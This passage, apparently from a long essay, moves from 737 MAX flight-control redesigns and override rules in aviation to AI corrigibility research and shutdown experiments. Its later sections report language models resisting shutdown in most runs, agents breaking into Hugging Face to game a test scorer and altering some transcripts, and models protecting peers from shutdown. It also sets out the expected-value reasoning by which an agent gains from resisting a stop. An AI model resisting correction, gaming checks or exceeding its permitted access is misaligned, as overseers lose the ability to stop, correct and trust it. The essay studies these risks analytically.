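Boeing also gave each flight control computer the ability to stop the other from trimming, to address a failure that played no part in either accident. During their review, Boeing and the FAA found that a fault inside one computer, possibly in a single chip, could run the stabilizer without any false sensor reading, and that the pilots would have had to react in time. Each computer now calculates the trim command and compares it with the commands sent. A counter increases while the calculated and sent commands disagree and decreases while they agree. When it reaches one second, the computer that detected the problem blocks the other's trim commands. At MCAS's speed, the stabilizer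 moves about a quarter of a degree in a second.

The standby computer makes this calculation with the same data as the active one. It can therefore detect a malfunctioning computer, but not a wrong angle of attack that both computers have accepted. On Qantas 72, two channels doing the same calculation shared an error in this way. The MAX relies on the sensor comparison to detect bad data.

EASA also found that a failure in one bundle of wires between the cockpit and the stabilizer could have caused runaway trim, moving the stabilizer without a command. This was possible even though a rule on separating wires had applied to the MAX from the start. Boeing had to reroute the wires before the aircraft returned to service.

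The new runaway-stabilizer checklist applies when the stabilizer moves continuously or in a way that does not suit the flight conditions, so it clearly covers intermittent trim, which the 2019 version did not. Its memorised steps include controlling the airspeed with the thrust levers and using electric trim to reduce the force on the column. In 2019, the electric trim instruction was in a note.

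### The false stall warning and the third source

None of these changes would have silenced the captain's stick shaker on Ethiopian 302. The new software stops MCAS from acting on a false angle-of-attack reading, but that reading can still set off a stall warning and corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays. EASA observed that successive versions of the 737 had come to depend more on angle-of-attack data and relied heavily on the crew to manage the failure of one sensor.

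In simulator sessions, EASA's evaluators found that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed gave the crew too much to do. The revised procedure includes an improvised remedy that allows pilots to stop a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker.

EASA let the MAX fly again in January 2021 but got Boeing to agree to develop a more reliable source of angle-of-attack data for the largest model, the MAX 10, and then fit it to aircraft already in service. Boeing also agreed to take part in a full study of how well the cockpit alerts worked for crews. The MAX had inherited a system of simple, separate warning lights, which the rules for derivative aircraft had let Boeing keep. EASA did not consider either issue an immediate danger.

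The US Congress made part of this compulsory. A deadline at the end of 2022 would have required a modern alerting system on the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest models, which the FAA had not yet certified. Shepardson and Catchpole report in *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* that Congress waived the deadline. In exchange, Congress required Boeing to pay for two improvements across the MAX fleet. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* describes them as a third source of angle-of-attack data and a switch to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

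The third source is "synthetic", meaning that a computer estimates the angle of attack from other measurements. In steady, wings-level flight through still air, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the climb angle. If the nose is 6 degrees up and the climb angle is 2 degrees, the angle of attack is about 4 degrees. Because the estimate doesn't depend on a vane, ice or a bird strike on a vane need not affect it. It can also show which of two disagreeing vanes is wrong. But two vanes frozen at similar angles would still outvote it in a simple vote, so its usefulness in that case depends on how much weight the software gives to a source that fails for different reasons.

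The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) said it had required updates to the flight control software and crew alerting, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, and AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that this model has the enhanced angle-of-attack system. European and Canadian approval was still outstanding the next day. *FAA certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026) that day quoted a Boeing executive who expected it in "probably a couple months". Boeing planned to begin deliveries in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

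The MAX 10's approval set the deadlines for the other models. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that, under the law, any MAX that receives its first airworthiness certificate more than a year after that approval, in October 2027, must belong to a design with both improvements. Three years after the approval, in October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX without them. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, a notice to airlines, confirms that the law also covers the MAX 7 and that instructions for installing the new hardware were to follow the MAX 10's approval. Until the 2029 deadline, more than ten years after Ethiopian 302, existing aircraft may still fly with two vanes and no switch for the false warning.

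### What the aviation rules guarantee

US and European rules treat autopilots, automatic thrust and stability augmentation separately, and each guarantees something different.

An autopilot must have a quick disconnect control and must not create a hazard when a pilot overpowers it. Under FAA guidance, it should also disengage when a pilot applies enough force to show a clear intention to overpower it. A manufacturer that chooses another design must show that overpowering the autopilot is safe. Airbus modified the A300 autopilot to disengage in this way. On China Airlines Flight 140, an A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994, the autopilot had trimmed the nose up while a pilot was pushing the column to lower it.

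For automatic thrust, pilots must be able to move the levers without excessive force, and the system must not create a potential hazard when they do. This wording deals with the moment when a pilot is applying force. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the danger came only after the first officer had probably let go of the levers, so a designer who tested only what happens during the push could miss it.

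MCAS came under the rule for stability augmentation, which requires that pilots be able to counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength. The version in force when the MAX returned to service also required a clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if the pilot were unaware of it, and required that the aircraft remain safely controllable after any single failure.

The rule did not specify what should happen if the pilot corrected only part of a mistrim and the system acted again. The FAA's principle about timeliness closes much of this gap for the MAX's stabilizer, because manufacturers can no longer assume that the pilot will respond promptly and completely.

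### Emergency stops and the EU AI Act

Factory machinery has long had a stricter rule on resetting. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that the stop function be available at all times and take priority over the machine's other functions. The stop command stays in force until someone deliberately resets the device. Resetting it must not restart the machine, but may only allow a separate command to do so.

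The original MCAS did the reverse, because the end of a pilot's correction led to its next command. The cutout switches came closer to the standard, because they kept the motor off until someone moved them back. But when the Ethiopian crew restored power, MCAS could trim again without a separate command to restart it. A system built on the principle of ISO 13850 would have returned power to the thumb switches and left MCAS off until a pilot re-engaged it.

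ISO 13850 can't fully apply to an aircraft, which has no equivalent of a stationary machine. The standard covers a milder form of this problem by allowing some machines to keep their power during a controlled stop, since cutting it immediately could leave a heavy part moving with no brakes. The MAX's cutout switches cut power at once and left the stabilizer where it was. A useful stop on an aircraft has to leave the pilots with a working means of control.

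The EU's AI Act extends the idea of override to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

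These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that July that an amending law had postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

Article 14 would not have governed the systems in these accidents. The Act excludes military systems such as Patriot. Aircraft have their own certification law, and the EU is to incorporate the Act's requirements into it when it writes rules for AI in aviation. MCAS also followed fixed rules written by engineers, and the Act does not generally count such software as AI.

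The article is broader than ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, but less exact. It covers the operator's understanding of the system and tendency to trust it too much, both of which mattered in the Patriot shootdowns. Unlike the standard, it does not specify what a system may do after a person has reversed its output. A system could accept every correction and produce the same output again five seconds later, and whether this counted as effective oversight would be a matter of interpretation.

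### Colgan Air 3407: when the pilot was wrong

A guaranteed override also lets a mistaken operator overrule a machine that is right. On the night of 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, was approaching Buffalo, New York, with 49 people on board. The pilots did not notice their speed falling. At about 131 knots, the stick shaker activated to warn of a stall, and the autopilot disconnected.

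The correct response was to lower the nose and add full power. The captain added some power but pulled the column back, and the NTSB found that this pull caused the stall. Manoeuvring increased the load on the wing to about 1.4 times normal, and the wing stalled at about 125 knots. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load, so in level flight the wing would not have stalled until the aircraft slowed to roughly 125/√1.4, or 106 knots. When the warning came, the aircraft was still about 25 knots above that speed.

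The Q400 also had a stick pusher, which pushes the column forward when the wing is at or very near a stall. It operated three times, and the captain pulled against it. The aircraft crashed into a house, killing everyone on board and one person on the ground. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's inappropriate response to the stick shaker.

The pusher received accurate data and worked correctly, but it failed to save the aircraft because its designers had let the pilot overpower it. On an Airbus in normal law, the computers would have limited the angle of attack in response to the same pull, and the wing would probably not have stalled.

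On both Colgan 3407 and Ethiopian 302, the stick shaker was warning of a stall and the captain pulled back against something that was forcing the nose down. The angle-of-attack reading was correct on the Colgan flight, and the captain needed to stop pulling, but it was false on the Ethiopian flight, where the captain had to pull to stay in the air. Software that measures only the force on the column can't distinguish between these cases, so an override that responds to force alone would let both captains raise the nose.

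Better training would have helped too. The NTSB criticised pilots' limited training in full stalls and in how a stick pusher behaves. A pilot who has never felt the column move forward by itself may well mistake the movement for a fault and resist it.

### Boeing, Airbus and the last word

On its fly-by-wire airliners, Boeing lets pilots exceed the flight computers' limits. On the 777, the computers turn the control wheel back when the aircraft banks beyond about 35 degrees, but a pilot who applies more force can bank further. Boeing's stated philosophy is that the pilot has final authority over the aircraft's operation. Airbus uses firm limits. In normal law, an A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees even if the pilot holds the sidestick fully over.

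Firm limits help when a pilot has no time to be careful. To avoid a mountain, an Airbus pilot can immediately pull the stick fully back, and the computers will hold the wing just short of a stall. A pilot without that protection has to find the limit by feel, and may stay too far below it or stall. Boeing's approach works better when the designers did not foresee the situation or the computers have the wrong data. The passengers on Qantas 72 would have been better off if the captain could have overridden the computers by pulling harder.

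Airbus's practice of dropping the firm limits when the computers detect unreliable data can also be dangerous, because it can transfer authority to the pilots when they are least able to use it. Ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The computers detected the fault and, as designed, dropped the firm protection against a stall. The pilot flying then pulled the nose up and kept it there while the stall warning sounded.

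The choice between giving final authority to the pilot or the stall protection should depend on how often each is right when they disagree, not on how often each is right overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that they disagree on ten of ten million flights, and that the protection is wrong on three of those ten. The protection has worked properly on 9,999,997 flights but is wrong in 30 per cent of the conflicts. Giving it final authority would result in three errors, compared with seven if the pilot had final authority. If the sensors were poorer and the protection were wrong in seven of the ten conflicts, the pilot should have final authority. The comparison must also account for the harm caused by each error. The false command on Qantas 72 injured at least 119 people, whereas the pilot's mistaken pull on the control column on Colgan 3407 killed 50.

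By these criteria, the case for giving the original MCAS any authority over the pilot was weak. It could act on data from one sensor, and the aircraft was safe to fly without it. Pilots nominally had final authority because the trim switch always overrode MCAS, but they had to override it repeatedly.

The redesign avoids most of the dispute by making MCAS too weak to endanger the aircraft. If it trims wrongly, the pilots can hold the nose up with the column for as long as they need. A stall protection system cannot be made this weak, because it must be able to override a pilot who is pulling hard. It therefore needs sensors that do not all fail for the same reason. It also needs an off switch that takes a deliberate action separate from the pull, so that a startled pilot does not disable it by reflex. Airbus's procedure after Lufthansa 1829, in which the crew switches off two air data units,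 meets the second need, although pilots have to carry it out while the aircraft is diving.

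## Mechanical persistence and AI systems with a reason to resist

After the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut power to the trim motor, MCAS still issued a nose-down command, which had no effect. Its software did not record whether anyone was trying to stop it. This is mechanical persistence, in which a system gains nothing by resisting a correction but continues to act against it because its logic ignores or misreads it.

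In incentive-driven resistance, a system acts to avoid being corrected or stopped because the correction would hinder its goal. An operator may not be able to distinguish this from mechanical persistence, since in both cases the machine keeps doing what the operator is trying to prevent. Telling them apart requires changing the conditions and watching what the system does.

### Three tests

- The prospect test: announce a stop without carrying it out. A mechanical system cannot react until the stop arrives, but a system with an incentive may act beforehand.
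- The route test: block the system's usual way of acting, and see whether it finds another that its designers did not provide.
- The consequences test: keep the task, the instructions and the means of stopping the same, and change only what will happen after the stop. If the behaviour changes, the system is responding to what it stands to lose.

MCAS shows no sign of an incentive on any of them. Reaching for the cutout switches had no effect on MCAS until the pilot moved them. With the motor off, MCAS had no other way to move the stabilizer, and when the crew restored power, it issued the same kind of command as before. It also had no input that represented the consequences of being stopped, so changing those consequences could not have changed its commands.

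The route test can mislead if a system has backups. Airbus had specified in advance the handover between flight control computers that occurred on Qantas 72, to cope with broken equipment, but it could look like a search for another route.

A negative result is also weaker evidence than a positive one, because a system may have an incentive to resist but not do so if the disadvantages of resisting are too great.

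### A reward of 10 and a 30 per cent chance of being stopped

Suppose an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, receives a reward of 10 if it finishes a task and nothing if someone stops it first. The chance of being stopped is 30 per cent, so if the agent does nothing to prevent it, its expected reward is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If ruling out the stop reduces the reward by *c*, the agent gets 10 − *c*. Prevention therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever *c* is less than 3.

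The agent's only goal in this example is to finish the task, which it can't do once it has been stopped. This gives it a reason to resist even without a wish to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

If the agent assigns a value of *s* instead of zero to being stopped, it will give up at most 0.3 × (10 − *s*) in value to prevent the stop.

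| Value of being stopped | Expected value if the agent does nothing | Most it will pay to prevent the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 10.6 | Nothing; it will pay up to 1.4 to make sure of being stopped |

If prevention carries a penalty of 2, the agent resists in the first row but not in the second, although only the consequences of being stopped differ. If the penalty is 4, the agent doesn't resist in any row and would appear harmless in all three tests. Doubling the reward to 20 would raise the first row's threshold to 6, and the same agent would then resist.

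The calculation assumes that the agent cares only about the reward and learns nothing from someone's wish to stop it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that neither assumption is safe. Staying in operation may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing could do harm. If the request convinces the agent that finishing the task is worth less than zero, it does better by stopping. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that an AI system about to cause a catastrophe will be hard to shut down, which he thinks needs much stronger premises than its supporters have given. The calculation still holds, but only for an agent that meets both assumptions.

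### Corrigibility

One response is to design an agent without an incentive to resist correction. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. At a minimum, it must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they are broken. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

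It is easy to make a simple system shut down at the press of a button, but harder when the system is capable enough to consider interfering with the button or with the people who might press it. MCAS had no such capability, so it was an easy case, but its stop was badly designed.

Soares and colleagues give an agent one measure of value for its normal work and another for shutting down after someone presses the button. They prove that if shutting down is worth too little, the agent will sacrifice some value to prevent the press. In the example above, where preventing the press uses up 2 units of value, the agent does so if shutting down is worth less than 10 − 2/0.3, or about 3.3. They also prove that if shutting down is worth too much, the agent will sacrifice value to get the button pressed, possibly by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers.

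The obvious solution is to make the two outcomes equally valuable, as in the row of the table where being stopped is worth 10. Armstrong proposed an early form of this in *Utility indifference* (2010). The agent receives compensation, recalculated as its prospects change, for whatever it expects to lose by being stopped. It then has no reason to give up even a little value to change the chance that someone will press the button.

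Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in their version of this method. One is that the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown working. Suppose it is writing software to control construction machinery, and making the machines halt when someone presses the button would take slightly more effort. The agent will not make that effort, because the compensation leaves it no worse off if the machines keep running.

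The other fault is that the agent has an incentive to get itself shut down whenever there is bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a device that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a shutdown would be 10. Because the compensation for a shutdown matches that figure, the agent values the arrangement at 10 and builds the device.

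Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal yet met all their requirements, and suggested that a solution might need a framework other than maximising a measure of value.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error could acquire an incentive to avoid interruption even if it began without one. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and someone then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. If we ignore the time the robot takes to go out, these interruptions cut the average reward for carrying from 1 to 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted the boxes carried in.

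"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. Whether an agent learns this can depend on how its learning method estimates the value of each action. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, base the estimate partly on the value of the step that follows. Q-learning uses the best next action available, while Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes, including one that a person forces on it.

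Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. If the best next action is worth 1, a forced stop is worth 0, and people force a stop half the time, Q-learning values the next step at 1, but interruptions lower Sarsa's estimate to an average of 0.5. A small change fixes Sarsa by making it learn, after an interruption, from an action it would have chosen itself.

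These guarantees hold only in the long run and under restrictive conditions. During learning, some attempts to interrupt must fail at random so that the agent explores enough. The chance of failure can shrink towards zero. The designers must also have specified the right reward. It was unclear whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly use some of these methods to train language models.

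Orseau and Armstrong also left open what happens when an agent gets advance notice of an interruption. They thought this might need "a completely different solution". A language model has such notice when it reads that its next step will shut it down.

### The off-switch game

Indifference removes the incentive to resist but does not give the agent a reason to want correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how uncertainty about a person's preferences could provide one. In its model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm.

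The table below uses invented figures. The action is worth 10 if it helps the person and −20 if it harms them, and switching off is worth 0. The last column assumes the person is equally likely to make a mistake in either case.

| Robot's estimate of the chance that the action helps | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate above which acting at once is better |
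|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot with serious doubts will defer even to a rather unreliable person, but one that is certain it is right will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake, whether or not its certainty is justified. The A330 computers on Qantas 72 had the same weakness in their design, although they were not choosing between options in this way. The design gave the captain's pull on the stick no weight as evidence that the angle-of-attack reading was false.

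Deferring is not always right, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Their model of human error is more forgiving than the one in the table because it assumes that the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of belief and error, on the grounds that the original assumptions were usually unrealistic.

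Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as doubtful as possible, because it would be of little use. In the model, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the person's wishes another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection a year earlier. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drugs produce the most and experiment to find out, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty helps only if the agent treats the attempt to stop it as evidence that its aim is wrong.

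### The shutdown experiments

In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested whether language models would allow themselves to be shut down during a task. A model worked through a series of maths problems and was told partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad describes the fuller version of the study, which covered thirteen models and counted a model as resisting if it answered later questions anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

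Instructions made a large difference to how often the models resisted shutdown. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task left the rate at 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

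*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that models were also more likely to resist when the instruction not to interfere was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. These are supposed to take priority over the user's. The placement may explain why *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites resistance rates of up to 97 per cent for models explicitly told not to interfere.

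Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment and offered a less alarming explanation. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports how often the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately across 1,000 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
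| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

These figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's. Google DeepMind counted any delay as non-compliance, even if the model only looked around before complying. Some runs also failed because the model stopped responding, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. In the runs with the 84 per cent rate, the model's written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its work whenever it did not comply. The clearest instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, over 500 runs. Zero cases in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and the researchers acknowledge that resistance could reappear in a larger sample or a modified test.

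They concluded that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no clear priority between them. A reader objected that the models had still reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, which is the kind of reasoning people worry about, and that a clear order had merely outweighed it. One of the researchers replied that such reasoning about a single assigned task is no evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation.

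Both points are compatible with the decision problem. The user's instructions supplied the goal and a shutdown threatened it, so incentives probably drove at least some of the resistance, without any wish to survive. Once the task was finished, a shutdown no longer threatened the goal, so both explanations predict the perfect compliance that the researchers found. That result is evidence mainly against a drive to survive for its own sake.

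The researchers tested whether consequences affected the model's behaviour by telling it that it would be wiped and replaced, and the behaviour did not change. But they ran this test only with the clearest instructions, when the model already complied every time. A weak preference for survival would have been easier to detect with the instructions that produced 84 per cent compliance, where a small effect could have led to resistance in more runs.

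### Follow-up studies

BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, also found that Google DeepMind's instructions removed the resistance in o4-mini. It used Palisade's looser measure, so the result does not depend on how strictly the researchers defined compliance. It did not test whether more pressure to finish the task would bring the resistance back.

Falling rates are hard to interpret on their own. In discussing models that deliberately underperform, *Why did my model do that?* notes that if the behaviour becomes steadily rarer as instructions become clearer, the model may have been confused, or it may have had a motive that a firm enough order could override. Grok 4's results fit either explanation.

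*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of self-preservation and rated the evidence "weakly plausible". One study tested 16 models in invented crises where the model could preserve its goal only by causing harm. A model that did so may just have been solving the problem it was given. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that researchers find such behaviour by looking for it, so its frequency in ordinary use is unknown.

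Some newer tests change fewer things at once. *Existential Indifference* describes one that asks a model to decide whether a software upgrade is worthwhile. The model is the current system in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. If it exaggerates the cost of switching only when it would be replaced, the difference is unlikely to come from confusion about the task. But an answer to a hypothetical question is not an attempt to avoid being stopped. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* recommends ruling out ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion before drawing conclusions about motive.

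### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

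The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and errors in the test made many agents' tasks impossible. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack seemed mainly intended to discover how the automatic scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

The agents, then, seem to have been trying to pass the test, not to stay in operation. The incident is still relevant to the route test because, when they had no legitimate way to succeed, they tried several others that nobody had provided. They also acted on a prediction that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They worked hard to get past that check, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it. MCAS also acted on false information, but it could respond only with the one command its designers had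 written.

Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances but helped the others. Some of these agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose even if they were seeking their own reward.

The evidence about motives has weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. The agents had made small changes to about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The agents also did not all behave alike. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes the reasoning of one that judged the activity malicious and declined to join.

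### When persistence is a habit

The distinction between mechanical and incentive-driven persistence may be less clear for systems that learn. Training can reward a model thousands of times for continuing past obstacles until a task is complete. The model may then treat a shutdown as another obstacle, even when continuing no longer serves any goal. The MCAS reset rule similarly came from an older function in which it made sense, but a model can acquire such a rule through training without anyone writing it.

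Training may affect how models respond to shutdown, though the evidence is limited. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. The study used a questionnaire, and a stated preference does not establish a motive. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, describes models that protected other models from shutdown, "often without explicit incentives". This could be a habit, or it could serve a goal that the experimenters had not identified. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigations into whether particular training runs had reinforced such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

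A trained habit would probably give mixed results on the tests.

| | Stop announced | Usual route blocked | Only the consequences changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | No reaction | No new route | No change |
| Trained habit | May react | May find a new route | Little or no change |
| Agent in the decision problem | Prevents the stop if this is cheap enough | Tries another route if this is cheap enough | Resists more or less, depending on what it would lose |

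The consequences test is therefore the most useful of the three for separating a habit from an incentive. It won't always give a clear answer, because a model may have learned to persist only when a situation looks important, which would resemble calculating the consequences. The objection is correct that the distinction between the two kinds of persistence can be unclear, and the same model may show both in different settings. But MCAS is not a borderline case, since it neither learned nor compared outcomes.

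### Matching the remedy to the cause

Designers can fix mechanical persistence by correcting the rule that causes it, limiting the system's authority, and giving operators a way to stop it that leaves them in control. These measures work because the system will not try to get around them.

A system with an incentive to resist being stopped needs a stop that does not depend on its cooperation. *The Law of Stop* notes that a language model's output does nothing until the surrounding program carries it out, so a stop built into that program can work whatever the model produces. Clear instructions about priorities are easy to give and, on Google DeepMind's evidence, very effective. But they are a poor final safeguard because an instruction is, in the words of *The Law of Stop*, "only another consideration the model weighs".

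Soares and colleagues also warn against leaving the incentive in place and adding penalties for acting on it, since a capable agent would search for actions the penalties did not cover. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. Removing the incentive would be better, but it can make the system less useful. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to have no preference between longer and shorter games. Such an agent has no reason to prolong its operation, even when doing so would be harmless and valuable. If a long game offered 10 coins and a short one offered 1, an agent that chose between them at random would collect 5.5 on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 10.

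If a model resists shutdown out of habit, changing the stakes is unlikely to help much, and developers have to correct the habit through training. Thorstad supports the suggestion that they include many shutdown requests in training, so that complying becomes the familiar response.

It is also harder to confirm that a remedy has worked on a language model than on MCAS. The software in a 737 can't distinguish a simulator from a flight, so a realistic simulation is good evidence of what it will do in the air. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance instructions and failed to comply, its reasoning questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The share was 89 per cent among the smaller number of failures after an instruction to allow the shutdown. A model whose reasoning treats the shutdown as a possible test may behave differently when its reasoning treats the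 shutdown as real.
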